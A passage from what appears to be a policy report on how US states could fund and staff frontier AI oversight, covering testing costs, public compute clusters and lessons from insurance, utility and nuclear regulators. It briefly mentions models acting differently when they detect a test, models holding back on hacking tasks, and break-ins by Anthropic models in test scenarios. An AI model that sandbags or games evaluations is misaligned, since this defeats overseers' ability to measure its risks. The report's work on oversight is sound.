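Testing a frontier model takes far less computing power than training one, because a tester only has to run the finished model, though often thousands of times. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train V3, released in December 2024 (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). A server with eight of the same chips would need about 40 years to repeat that training.

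### What would an agency use computing power for?

The simplest way to test a company's model is to send it requests. The model runs on the company's chips and the agency pays by the token, so the agency needs no special hardware except isolated machines for AI agents to work in.

An agency might also run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own machines. It could use them to practice testing, or to read confidential reports without sending the text to a developer. If chips rent for $3 an hour each, an eight-chip server running day and night costs about $210,000 a year, and the largest models may need more than one server. Practicing on them would be realistic because several leading Chinese developers release their models' weights. Prabhakar and colleagues cite assessments from mid-2026 that put the best Chinese systems three to eight months behind the strongest closed American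 ones.

Research on a model's internals needs the most computing power. One server is enough for small studies of an open-weight model, but experiments that repeatedly retrain a large model need a cluster of servers. The state's own hardware hardly matters for research on a company's secret model, because the weights should stay on the developer's servers.

### Why do agents cost so much to test?

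In a question-and-answer test, the model reads a short question and writes an answer. An agent works in steps, and at each step it normally rereads everything it has done so far, so the total amount of rereading grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 tokens at each step and rereads all its earlier work before the next. Over 20 steps it rereads about 200,000 tokens. Over 400 steps it rereads about 80 million, or 400 times as much for a task 20 times as long. Developers charge much less for rereading than for writing, so the cost grows more slowly than the rereading. At $25 per million tokens written and 50 cents per million reread, roughly what Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, the short task costs about 60 cents and the long one about $50. Agents can save money by summarizing their earlier work, but they may lose important details.

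Published costs vary just as widely. In April 2025, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis told TechCrunch that it had spent $2,767 running seven standard benchmarks on OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers. Running the same benchmarks on GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, cost $109. Later that year, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project led by Princeton researchers, reported spending about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by agents at coding, science and other tasks. Each attempt cost less than $2 on average, but most of the tasks were short by the standards of late 2026.

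Reading transcripts of what AI agents did can cost more than running the agents. METR estimated the credits for its six days at OpenAI at $400,000, or about $300 for each of its roughly 1,300 transcripts.

Prabhakar and colleagues cite a finding that the price of getting AI answers of a given quality fell by a factor of more than 280 in the two years to late 2024. A regulator benefits less than most customers because it has to test the newest models on the longest tasks they can manage.

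### A worked example

Suppose DIGIT wanted to know how well a new model could hack. It sets 100 long tasks and runs each one 20 times, ten in an obvious test and ten in a disguised one, to check for evaluation awareness. Every figure below is an assumption or follows from one:

| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 |
| Attempts at each task | 20 |
| Total attempts | 2,000 |
| Cost per attempt (400 steps, at the prices above) | $50 |
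| Cost of running the model | $100,000 |
| Cost of having an AI model read the transcripts, at $25 each | $50,000 |
| Total | $150,000 |

The total excludes staff time, building the tasks and renting the isolated machines. It is less than half of $350,000, the middle estimate for the yearly cost of one post in DIGIT's illustrative technical office. At the same prices, a question-and-answer test with 1,000 questions, ten attempts at each and 1,000-token answers would cost about $250.

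The reading cost is the figure most likely to be too low. At METR's $300 a transcript, reading all 2,000 would cost $600,000. METR's transcripts were extremely long, but the gap between the two reading costs shows how much an agency could save by employing someone who knows which transcripts to read closely.

Rare behavior also makes testing more expensive. If a model does something dangerous in one attempt out of 100, ten attempts have only about a 10% chance of showing it. A 95% chance of seeing it would require 299 attempts, which would cost about $15,000 for a single task.

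Testing groups of agents is even more expensive. Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026) quotes Jeannette Wing, a Columbia University computer scientist helping to lead New York's new AI research center, who told Politico that "swarms of autonomous agents" call for new testing techniques. At $50 an agent, recreating the group of about 1,200 from the Hugging Face incident once would cost $60,000.

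So a state can afford to test a few models thoroughly, but it might not be able to afford to test every release. If five developers each released four models a year, 20 tests at $150,000 each would cost $3 million, as much as eight or nine staff posts. Someone with technical judgment would have to decide which models deserved a full test.

### California's CalCompute

California has not funded or built CalCompute, the public computing cluster that SB 53 provides for. That part of the act takes effect only if the state appropriates money for it, and the state left the project out of its budget in May 2026, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026).

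An independent group then organized a consortium with GovOps's approval. It includes researchers from seven California universities and plans to produce the report that the statute calls for by January 1, 2027. A nonprofit that also uses the name CalCompute has been asking for donations to pay for the report, and tells donors that it is not a government agency. Under the statute, the GovOps secretary and legislative leaders would have appointed the consortium's members, so legislators may give the volunteers' report less weight. The report would also be only a plan for the cluster, which the state would still have to fund and build.

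The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, doesn't give regulators any right to use CalCompute. It leaves recommendations on how to choose users and projects to the report, calls only for "reasonable efforts" to place the cluster within the University of California, and sets no security standard. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described CalCompute's purpose as supporting research and safety testing, but the statute doesn't mention testing.

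GovOps now wants to give testing a larger role. On November 16, it recommended a publicly owned CalCompute that independent researchers could use to test advanced models and evaluate safety measures. A surcharge on the fees that developers pay to independent verification organizations would help fund it, StateScoop reports. The surcharge wouldn't draw on the general budget, but it would raise nothing until GovOps had certified some of those organizations and developers had started paying them. The computing power would go to outside researchers, so Cal OES would still need to arrange its own.

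### New York's Empire AI and the Binghamton center

New York already has machines through Empire AI, a $500 million partnership between the state, universities and private donors that provides computing power for research. The first machines are at the University at Buffalo. Empire AI's seven founding members include Columbia, Cornell and the state and city university systems, according to SUNY, the state system. At least three more institutions have joined. In 2026, Governor Hochul proposed an expansion that would make Empire AI 11 times as powerful.

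None of Empire AI's members is a regulator. DIGIT's most likely route to its machines is through the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, which Hochul launched on November 10, 2026. More than 80 scientists will take part from their own institutions, and the center will use Empire AI to test the most advanced models independently, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026). The center's main asset is its people, and it is not a data center, although Spangler (2026), in *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*, called it the state's own testing facility.

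Donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg who chairs Empire AI's board, gave $30 million for the center. Binghamton University's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Center for AI Responsibility and Research* says this money pays for leadership, researchers and their work. It describes a further $25 million, which was only a proposal at the time, as public money for a building and equipment, while reports from November call it a research investment. Spread over ten years, the $30 million gift would provide $3 million a year, enough to cover the 20 tests in the example but not a staff as well.

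DIGIT is better connected to this center than California's regulators are to CalCompute. The center will work with DIGIT at the state's request, FingerLakes1.com reports, and Hochul's office hopes the center's researchers will scrutinize the safety frameworks that developers publish under the RAISE Act. But that hope doesn't entitle DIGIT to the researchers' time, so DIGIT should get a written agreement on how many days of their work it can call on and how soon after an incident they would be available.

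The center also has no legal right to access a developer's model. Its scientists can buy ordinary access or negotiate for more, but a company could refuse to let them test an unreleased model. Binghamton University says the center will work with partners in industry and government. Those partnerships might bring better access, but scientists who depend on a company for one project may be reluctant to criticize it in another.

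| | Who may use it | Does the regulator have a claim on it? | Is it suitable for confidential models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalCompute | Undecided | None in the statute | Not built, and the law sets no security standard |
| Empire AI | Researchers at member institutions and the Binghamton center | None stated; DIGIT can probably work through the center | Doubtful, unless it has a separate secure area |
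| Binghamton center | Its own scientists | It will work with DIGIT at the state's request | Depends on the machines it uses and on developers' terms |

Many people from different institutions share Empire AI, so it is a poor place to keep a company's secret weights. It would suit research on open-weight models, including tests that DIGIT could later use on closed ones. Prabhakar and colleagues warn against judging a public supercomputer by its size, because access rules determine who can use it. A small locked server that DIGIT controlled would be more useful than a share of a huge university machine for reading an incident report.

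### Should regulators accept free credits?

Developers could solve the cost problem by giving regulators free use of their models. METR's OpenAI credits were worth more than the middle estimate of what one DIGIT post costs per year. A nonprofit can reasonably accept such help if it discloses the arrangement, but a regulator that accepted it would depend on a company's generosity to investigate that company.

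The company could offer fewer credits after a critical report. It could also slow the testing by limiting how many tokens the tester can process per minute. The 2,000 attempts in the example involve about 160 billion tokens, nearly all of them reread. If reread tokens counted toward the limit, the test would take under seven hours at the 400 million tokens a minute that METR eventually had at OpenAI, but about eight weeks at 2 million.

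Discounts create a milder version of the same problem. In June, Newsom announced a contract that gives California's agencies Anthropic's Claude at half price. The contract is for improving government services, and a state can still regulate a company whose software it buys. But if Cal OES depended on discounted Claude to read incident reports, it would have a reason to worry about losing the discount when it received a report from Anthropic.

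An agency that rents chips may still depend on frontier AI developers or their investors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft control two-thirds of the global cloud market, according to California Compute, a coalition that campaigns for CalCompute. Google builds frontier models, Amazon has invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. For the most sensitive work, an agency could use a smaller provider or buy its own server.

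The state would do best to charge all large developers a fee and use it to buy access at the normal price. Each company would still pay, but none could reduce the budget for tests of its own models. New York charges such a fee, though it is unclear whether DIGIT may spend it on testing. Alternatively, a legislature could require every developer to provide a fixed amount of free testing credits. Developers would have to guarantee a certain speed and could not see the results first. The agency would then have a right to the credits and would not have to rely on the developers' goodwill.

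### Is computing power or people the tighter limit?

An ordinary office computer is enough to check that documents are complete (level 1), and the only thing in short supply might be a clerk's time. Judging the documents' substance (level 2) takes little more computing power but requires specialists.

Staffing is also a tighter limit than computing power for most incident reports (level 3), because a short report costs almost nothing to process. A case like the Hugging Face attack is an exception. Two excellent engineers with no money for AI tools couldn't get through 70,000 messages in time to be useful, so an agency should keep a reserve of a few hundred thousand dollars for emergencies.

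Testing a few released models (level 4) is limited mainly by staffing, since the computing for a serious test costs less than half as much as employing one specialist for a year. Computing could become the larger expense if a state tested every release or looked for very rare behavior across many tasks. Extra money would not buy access to unreleased models, though.

Inspecting unreleased models and confirming a halt (level 5) mostly uses the developer's computing power. The state needs a legal right to inspect and staff who can follow what the company's systems are doing. Without those staff, buying a supercomputer would help the state little with either task.

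## What can be learned from state insurance regulators?

American states have regulated insurers since the nineteenth century, and Congress confirmed in 1945 that the job was mainly theirs. Many insurers operate nationally, and judging whether one can pay its future claims takes mathematics that few officials could do without help. The states cope partly by sharing work through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), a nonprofit founded in 1871 that brings together the chief insurance regulators of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories.

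The NAIC has no power over insurers. Its staff assist the state regulators, who alone make policy and supervise companies (White, Johnston and Thompson, 2025, *Summary of Comments on the Proposed 2026 NAIC Budget*).

### How do the states share the work?

The NAIC drafts model laws, which a legislature can adopt, change or ignore. Its accreditation program gives legislatures a reason to adopt the most important ones. About every five years, outside reviewers check whether a state's insurance department has the required laws, enough qualified staff and sound examination files. Other states rely on an accredited department's examinations instead of repeating them, so insurers based in a state that lost its accreditation could face duplicate examinations. No outside reviewers check whether Cal OES or DIGIT is competent.

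Each insurer has a home state that watches its finances. If a group owns insurers in several states, one state's regulator takes the lead, coordinating examinations and telling the others what it finds. A small state therefore doesn't have to understand every large insurer that sells policies there.

Insurers file their financial statements once, in a central database, and regulators can usually read them within 24 hours, according to the NAIC's 2026 budget (NAIC, 2025). NAIC analysts also grade insurers' investments, so a state examiner who finds an unusual bond can look up its grade. Insurers pay a fee for each item, from $460 for a routine update to $8,000 for a complex new security.

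### Who pays for the shared staff?

The 2026 budget provided for 576 posts, of which 278 were in information technology and 168.5 in financial and market regulation. Nearly all of the money came from the industry and other users of the NAIC's services:

| Source of operating revenue, 2026 budget | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fees for filing financial statements | $51.6 million |
| License fees and administrative services, mainly from a registry of insurance agents | $37.9 million |
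| Grading and valuing investments | $36.3 million |
| Fees for other filings | $25.7 million |
| Publications and data | $18.0 million |
| Meetings, training and other | $3.3 million |
| Dues from states and territories | $2.6 million |
| Total | $175.2 million |

New York pays the maximum state dues of $150,000 a year, about the salary of one DIGIT assistant director. Insurers pay $30 in filing fees for every $1 million in premiums, up to about $544,000 for a group of companies.

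States still need large departments of their own. Maryland's insurance regulator will have $59.3 million in fiscal 2027, all from fees and assessments on the industry, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Analysis of the FY 2027 Maryland Executive Budget* (2026).

A trade group for mutual insurers has complained about the NAIC's growth. It warned that a large central staff could blur the line between supporting regulators and doing their job, and questioned whether a private organization should hold so much sensitive data. It also pointed out that policyholders end up paying. White and colleagues replied that the staff act only at the regulators' direction and that investment gains explained most of the growth in the NAIC's assets. The NAIC has since proposed spending $204.1 million in 2027, according to its *Budget* page.

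### Why can a regulator send the insurer an actuary's bill?

Actuaries estimate what an insurer will owe and how much it must set aside. Insurance departments employ some actuaries, but a difficult examination may require more for a few weeks, or one with a rare specialty. State examination laws, many based on a model from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, let the commissioner hire outside actuaries, accountants and other specialists and charge the reasonable cost to the company being examined.

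This saves a department from employing enough specialists for its busiest month. It also means that companies with complicated finances, not taxpayers or simpler insurers, pay for the extra work they cause. These companies can't easily refuse, because they need a license to do business.

The insurer pays the actuary, but the commissioner chooses the actuary and receives the findings. Under Illinois's AI law, the developer will both choose and pay its auditor.

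If an AI regulator could charge developers for examinations, it could hire a security engineer at the market rate without changing the state's pay grades. New York's fee divides DIGIT's general costs among all large developers, whereas an examination charge would make OpenAI pay the full cost of something like the Hugging Face investigation. However, the regulator would first need the power to examine developers, which none of the three frontier laws grants.

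### How does Florida check secret hurricane models?

Florida has a closer parallel to frontier AI. Insurers there set premiums with catastrophe models, computer simulations that generate thousands of imaginary storms and estimate the damage to insured buildings. Private firms sell most of these models and keep their inner workings confidential. According to a Florida Senate analysis, anyone with all of a model's internal details could replicate it, which would destroy its value to the vendor.

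In 1995, three years after Hurricane Andrew bankrupted several insurers, Florida created the Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology to decide which hurricane loss models were good enough. The commission's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities as of November 1, 2025* (2025) sets out its procedures in nearly 400 pages. The commission has 12 seats, for four officials, three actuaries and five professors from the state universities. Members receive travel expenses but no pay (Florida Statutes, *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology*, 2025).

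The commission judges each hurricane model against 38 standards in six groups: general, meteorological, statistical, vulnerability (how wind damages buildings), actuarial and computing. It revises the standards every two years. The 2025 edition includes standards on modeling companies' use of AI and requires the companies to show reviewers their policies for writing software with it.

Some of the tests work without anyone knowing the true risk. One uses imaginary houses identical except for the deductible, the part of a loss that the owner pays. The insurer's expected loss should fall as the deductible rises, so a model that shows otherwise has a fault. AI testers could use the same idea. If an AI model did consistently worse at hacking with more time and better tools, the tester would have reason to suspect that the test was faulty or the model was holding back.

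The commission relies on a "professional team" of 11 specialists whom the state hires on individual contracts. Three are meteorologists, and there are two each for statistics, actuarial science, computing and building damage. Five employees of the state's hurricane fund, which reinsures insurers against hurricane losses, provide support, and the fund covers the cost. The current review runs as follows:

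1. By November 1, 2026, each company submits evidence that its model meets every standard.
2. In January 2027, the commission identifies missing documents and technical questions.
3. Between January and April, the team visits each company.
4. In April and May, it returns if necessary to check corrections.
5. Between May and July, the commission votes.

During a visit, the company must show the team its data, code and trade secrets. The team also has the company run the model live, under the team's control, so that the company can't recalibrate it just to produce good results. Inspectors of AI models would need a similar safeguard.

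Trade secrets stay with the company as far as possible. Reviewers write their notes in workbooks, and the company removes any page it thinks contains a trade secret. Those pages go into an envelope, and the team leader signs across the seal. State staff open it only at a closed meeting of the commission, where the company presents the secrets to the commissioners. Reviewers may not discuss the secrets with the commissioners, and they must delete secret files from their computers and confirm that they have. These procedures would also suit on-site inspections of AI models.

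The commission votes in public by roll call, at least once for each group of standards, and a simple majority of those present decides. Members may abstain only if they have a direct financial conflict. A company whose model fails can appeal with new evidence.

Modeling companies submit to this review because the Florida Statutes require insurers to justify the hurricane costs in their rates with methods or models that the commission has accepted, and to use them without adjustment. A vendor that refused to open its model would lose those insurers as customers. Six models passed under the 2023 standards. One is a public model that Florida International University developed with state funding, which the state can compare with the private models.

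Florida also requires a company that finds a mistake to explain what the error was, when and how it was discovered, why it happened, how the company corrected it and how it will avoid similar errors. DIGIT could ask the same questions after an AI incident.

### What is wrong with Florida's system?

The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology defines an "accurate" hurricane model as one that meets the commission's standards, which is close to circular. This is partly excusable because a few storm seasons can't confirm an estimate of average losses over many centuries. But accepted models can give different loss estimates for the same house, so passing the review doesn't prove that a model is right. Consumer advocates have also long objected that homeowners pay premiums based on calculations they can't inspect.

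The commission depends on a few experts, and on politicians to appoint them. On November 1, 2025, five of its 12 seats were vacant, including those for meteorology, statistics and computing. The structural engineer was the only professor left. A vote requires seven members, so one absence would have blocked any decision. Florida's chief financial officer fills all five of the vacant seats, and the members' terms end when the officer's does. The state had changed chief financial officers earlier that year, which probably explains the vacancies. An AI panel would be safer with staggered terms that don't depend on one politician.

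Florida's schedule would also be too slow for frontier AI. Up to nine months pass between the deadline for submissions and the last votes, and a developer might well have replaced an AI model by then. The commission has a procedure for minor updates, but a new AI model often has abilities its predecessor lacked.

### The NAIC's center for catastrophe models

Few states could justify a panel like Florida's. In 2022 an NAIC task force recommended a shared center of expertise, according to NAIC's *Catastrophe Models Property* page. NAIC's *Catastrophe Risk Management Center of Excellence* now trains state regulators, advises them on catastrophe models and uses the models' results in research, but it doesn't approve models for the states.

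Access had been a problem for regulators here too. In a proposal for the center, the NAIC called vendors' proprietary information "a stumbling block" and recommended a platform open only to regulators, with agreements on how they could use vendors' data. The center is small, since the whole research department that houses it has only 12.5 posts in the 2026 budget. A central group of about that size could teach state officials to question an AI developer's report, but it would be too small to test every new model.

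### What are insurance regulators doing about AI?

Insurers use AI to set prices, handle claims and detect fraud. Under a model bulletin the NAIC adopted in 2023, insurers should govern these systems and keep records that regulators can examine. The NAIC then developed a set of standard questions, originally called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. Mondaq's *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* describes its four parts, which cover how much AI a company uses, how it manages the risks, details of its high-risk systems, and the data behind them.

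By December 2025, trade groups were heavily criticizing the project, and regulators expected ten insurers to take part in a trial, as Hilton (2025) reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. When the trial began on March 2, 2026, California had become the twelfth state to join, according to Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*. New York and Illinois, the other states with frontier laws, are not among the twelve.

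Bressler's *Technological Advancements Are Top of Mind at the NAIC* (2026) reports that states mostly questioned insurers based in their own territory and met weekly to compare notes. They relied on their existing examination powers to keep the answers confidential, according to February minutes (NAIC, 2026). Some states asked the questions during examinations of a company's finances or its treatment of customers, and others asked them in general inquiries, so the trial needed no new law.

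By the summer, regulators had reported modest results. They found that they could adapt the questions to individual companies but needed to define "AI program" and "governance program" more clearly, specify which systems were important enough to report, and clarify what information the first part required, according to NAIC (2026) minutes from July. They planned to survey the participating companies until September 30 and publish two more drafts. By August they had renamed the tool the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, according to NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026).

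These lessons are about the questionnaire, and don't show whether the answers helped anyone find a dangerous or unfair system. On this report's scale, the work is mostly level 1 and level 2. Still, the trial exposed unclear questions before most insurers had to answer them. New York and Illinois could test their draft incident forms in the same way, by asking a few developers to complete them using the facts of the Hugging Face attack.

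### What happens when a risk crosses company or state lines?

In September 2008 the Federal Reserve agreed to lend the insurance group AIG $85 billion to prevent its collapse. An AIG subsidiary that was not an insurer had promised to cover other firms' losses on mortgage investments, and state insurance regulators did not supervise that subsidiary. A federal agency was responsible for the parent company but did not understand the danger in time.

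AIG's state-regulated life insurers made the crisis worse. They had lent bonds for cash, and AIG had put much of that cash into mortgage securities. When the borrowers returned the bonds and wanted their cash back, AIG couldn't sell the securities without heavy losses. State regulators knew about the lending and had begun pressing AIG to reduce it, but not fast enough. In 2010 the NAIC revised its model law to give regulators more information about risks elsewhere in an insurer's corporate group.

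AI oversight could easily have the same gap. A developer may train a model in one state, run it in another and have a contractor build the tests. The four break-ins by Anthropic's models, for instance, happened in tests built by an outside partner. A lead state for each developer would help only if its officials could also ask about affiliates and contractors.

Problems developed more slowly in long-term care insurance, which pays for nursing homes and help at home. For years insurers charged too little because they overestimated how many customers would drop their policies and how much their investments would earn. When insurers asked to raise premiums, some states agreed and others refused or allowed much less, so people with similar policies paid different amounts depending on where they lived. Pennsylvania's regulator asked a court in 2009 to let it liquidate Penn Treaty, a troubled insurer,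 but the court did not order this until 2017. The NAIC has since set up a joint review of proposed increases, though each state can still ignore the review's advice.

Shared bodies can also run short of experts. The Insurance Compact, through which states jointly review certain insurance products, said in its 2026 budget request that its office had been too busy to convene its actuarial working group. It asked for money to hire an actuary with 10 to 15 years' experience.

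### Which of these advantages does AI oversight lack?

Insurance regulators can draw on long records of disasters and the damage they cause. Records of Atlantic hurricanes go back to 1851, and insurers have decades of claims showing what storms do to houses. Frontier AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, so a regulator can't compare a developer's estimate with past losses. Incident reports will help over time, but a few near misses won't be enough to estimate how likely a disaster is.

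Actuaries share methods, professional examinations and a code of conduct, so a state can hire one it doesn't know and still have a rough idea of what that person can do. AI testers have no equivalent qualification, so officials without technical training have a harder time choosing a contractor. Long-term care insurance shows that shared methods don't guarantee correct results, because qualified actuaries can all rely on the same wrong assumption.

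The NAIC can spread its costs across many companies. About 4,600 appear to have filed in 2025, since the 915 in groups that reached its maximum filing fee were a fifth of the total. A frontier AI regulator may have only five or ten companies to charge, so one company could hold up a large share of the budget by refusing to pay or suing.

State insurance regulators also had more time to develop than state AI regulators may get. The NAIC was more than a century old when it began accrediting state departments, around 1990. It could develop slowly because federal law left insurance mainly to the states. State AI regulators are just starting work, and Congress is already considering taking AI regulation away from them.

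Insurance regulators can keep a company out of the market, and this is the hardest of their advantages to replace. An insurer needs a license, and in Florida a hurricane model needs the commission's acceptance before insurers can use it to justify their rates. Registering frontier developers does not give New York and Illinois this power. A legislature could create some of Florida's leverage without a full licensing system by allowing state agencies to buy only AI models that had passed an independent review. This leverage would be weaker, because a large developer could afford to lose a state government's business.

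## What can be learned from state utility and cybersecurity regulators?

State utility commissions have strong power over electric and gas monopolies, which can't raise their prices without permission. But a utility knows far more than its commission about its own wires, pipes and costs. Commissions have had more than a century to learn how to question better-informed companies, yet California's experience with Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) shows that oversight can still go badly wrong.

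New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) is a closer comparison for AI. It has enforced technical security rules since 2017, and DIGIT is part of the same department.

### How does a commission question a company that knows more?

The main procedure is the rate case, in which a utility that wants more money has to justify the increase. The amount it may collect in a year is roughly:

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed rate of return × value of plant and equipment)

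A utility gains by overstating almost any of these. The rate of return is especially contentious because small differences involve large sums. If shareholders have put $5 billion into the equipment, an extra half percentage point on their return costs customers $25 million a year before tax.

The utility's managers and engineers submit written testimony under oath. The commission's staff and other parties send them detailed questions, called data requests, which the utility has to answer. Those parties can then file testimony from their own experts, and witnesses on all sides face cross-examination before a judge who works for the commission. Outsiders who need to see trade secrets sign a confidentiality agreement. Because the utility has to prove its case, an evasive answer can cost it money. An AI developer that gives DIGIT a vague answer loses much less, since it isn't asking DIGIT for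 anything.

Many states also pay for a consumer advocate, a public office that argues for households and hires its own experts. Since the early 1970s, 31 states have created one, according to a policy brief from Ivey Business School. The typical office had 15 employees and a budget of $2.0 million. Katz and Schneider (2023) surveyed advocates and found that their work has spread well beyond rate cases to working groups, task forces and legislative hearings. NARUC, the national association of utility commissioners, notes that commissions and advocates rely more on outside experts where their own staffs haven't grown.

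California goes further and reimburses private groups that take part. A group can claim the cost of its lawyers and experts from the utility, which passes it on to customers, but only if the group made a "substantial contribution" to the decision. This gives the state help from specialists it doesn't have to employ. A similar scheme could pay university researchers who find a serious flaw in a developer's safety framework. It would probably need new legislation, and small groups would struggle if they had to wait a year or more for their money.

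### Do experts change the result?

Consumer advocates seem to influence utility regulators' decisions. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, studied electricity rate reviews from 1980 to 2007. After controlling for other differences among states, they found that commissions in states with an advocate allowed shareholders a return 0.45 percentage points lower on average. Utilities in those states also went through fewer reviews, perhaps because they put off requesting rate increases they expected regulators to reject.

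Training the regulators may help too. *The Utility of Finance* (Azgad-Tromer and Talley, 2017, preliminary draft) examined nearly a thousand rate decisions in the United States and Canada. Commissions tended to settle on round numbers, especially 10%, even when interest rates had fallen. From 2008, a yearly workshop for commissioners and their staff included six hours of lectures on finance. Commissions that had sent someone to the lectures later approved returns about half a percentage point lower, a difference worth $25 million a year in the example above.

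That is a surprisingly large effect for one day of teaching, so it deserves some suspicion. Talley taught the course. The commissions also chose whether to attend, which the researchers partly addressed by comparing those that did with commissions that had attended the same workshop before it covered finance. A lower return isn't always a better decision either, since a commission might deliberately allow a higher one to encourage investment in a reliable grid.

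Even with all this expertise, regulators have allowed utilities returns significantly higher than several measures of what capital actually costs, according to Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025) in *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*. They also found that utilities choose strategically when to start a rate case. AI developers have a similar advantage because they decide when to release a model and when to revise a framework.

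### Why didn't California's oversight prevent PG&E's disasters?

In September 2010 a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, and killed eight people. Federal investigators blamed the company but also faulted the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) for failing to detect the weaknesses in PG&E's pipeline safety program. In November 2018 a worn hook on a PG&E transmission tower broke and started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E filed for bankruptcy and later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

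The CPUC had about a thousand employees and could inspect PG&E's equipment and fine the company. Its manual called for an audit of every utility district within five years, but California State Auditor's *Electrical System Safety* (2022) reports that from 2016 to 2020 its staff audited fewer than 70% of the districts that distribute power to customers. They missed parts of Butte County, where the Camp Fire burned, although the fire started at a transmission line, so a distribution audit might not have caught the fault. The manager in charge said staff chose districts according to risk but couldn't produce any record of how they did so.

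Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) had been able to issue penalties for audit findings since 2014, but had not issued one by November 2021. The commission fined a utility $2.5 million in 2021 for nearly 55,000 violations of a pole-inspection rule, but that fine followed an incident investigation rather than an audit. A year earlier, an audit of a single district had found about 2,400 similar violations, and the utility paid no penalty. The manager told the auditors that penalties don't necessarily improve compliance.

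More engineers would have helped with the missing audits but not the missing penalties. The manager said staff had missed the audits because they were too busy investigating fires. Incidents could also keep AI regulators from doing routine checks. In an office with two specialists, one case like the Hugging Face attack could take up all their time for months.

After the Camp Fire, California set up a specialist wildfire safety division, which became a separate Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety in July 2021. Each utility writes a yearly fire prevention plan, and the office decides whether to approve it. These plans are utility regulation's closest equivalent to a frontier AI framework, though none of the three AI laws requires a state agency to approve anything.

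The new office also had trouble. It conditionally approved PG&E's 2020 plan even though the plan didn't explain where tree trimming was most urgent. It found serious deficiencies in the plans of all three of the largest utilities but still gave them safety certificates, which affect how much they must repay to a fund for wildfire damage. In 2021 it began making utilities fix critical problems before it approved their plans. That July, a tree touched a PG&E line and started the Dixie Fire, which burned 963,000 acres.

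A monitor appointed by a federal court learned more, because PG&E was on probation for crimes connected with San Bruno and the monitor could check what its crews had done. The monitor found that PG&E had done some of its trimming in relatively low-risk areas and had skipped planned inspections where the danger was highest. In November 2021 the monitor reported that PG&E had not met the inspection commitments in its plans in any previous year. Someone who read only the plans could not have known this, just as an official who reads an AI developer's framework but never sees its records cannot know whether the developer follows it.

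State law did not let the office deny a utility a certificate for failing to carry out its last plan. The auditor asked the Legislature to change this, but it had not acted by October 2022, according to California State Auditor's *Report 2021-117 Recommendation Responses* (2022). The office disputed several of the auditor's findings. In March 2024 it still maintained that its process already made utilities concentrate on the riskiest areas (California State Auditor's *Report 2021-117 Recommendation 6 Responses* (2024)).

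### What can three nuclear experts do without binding power?

PG&E also runs California's last nuclear power plant, Diablo Canyon, but the state has no authority over its radiation safety. In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a permanent way to dispose of their waste. PG&E challenged the ban, and in 1983 the Supreme Court upheld it because the state's purpose was economic. Without a way to dispose of waste, a new plant could become very expensive. The court also said that Congress had left radiological safety to the federal government, so a ban based on safety would have been struck down.

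California found a way to monitor the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant anyway. A 1988 settlement over the plant's costs created the Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee, with three members who know the nuclear industry. The governor, the attorney general and the chair of the state's energy commission each appoint one. Members' pay originally included a retainer of $8,000 a year, according to a PG&E filing. The CPUC says the company's customers cover most of the committee's budget.

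The committee can't order PG&E to do anything, which is probably why it doesn't conflict with federal authority. But it can visit the plant, see operating records and question the people in charge. *Report on Fact-Finding Meeting with DCPP* (Budnitz, Wardell and McWhorter, 2023) describes a three-day review by one member and two consultants in March 2023. They met the site's vice president and the senior federal inspector, and went over the lessons from an emergency exercise and the long-term plans for the plant's equipment.

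The Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee exerts influence mainly through publicity. Under California's *Public Utilities Code section 712.1*, it sends its recommendations each year to the governor, the Legislature and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, among others, and PG&E has to respond. The committee had held 103 public meetings by the time of its *Thirty-Second Annual Report on the Safety of Diablo Canyon Nuclear Power Plant* (2022). Local opponents of the plant attend and write their own accounts, such as Mothers for Peace's *Report on Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee*.

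It is hard to say how much safer the committee has made the plant. The NRC concluded that Diablo Canyon operated safely in 2025, but its own inspectors spend thousands of hours a year on inspections there, so the committee's three part-time experts can't claim much of the credit. The committee has created a public record going back more than three decades and a place where residents can question experts. The NRC scheduled its 2026 public session during one of the committee's meetings. In 2022, when legislators made it possible to run the plant for longer, they also extended the committee's work until PG&E has moved all the spent fuel into dry storage.

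A state could cheaply create a committee like Diablo Canyon's for AI. Three experts with a right to visit each large developer, a duty to publish their findings and a guaranteed reply from the developer would learn more than an agency that only receives summaries. Such a committee might also survive a federal law that stopped states from regulating AI safety, depending on how Congress worded it. But the Diablo Canyon committee adds to the work of full-time federal inspectors who can shut a reactor down, and there are no such inspectors for AI.

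### How does DFS enforce its cybersecurity rule?

DFS proposed its cybersecurity regulation, known as Part 500, in September 2016. It took effect on March 1, 2017, and firms had two years to comply in full. It applies to the banks, insurers, cryptocurrency companies and other firms that DFS licenses, with exemptions for small ones.

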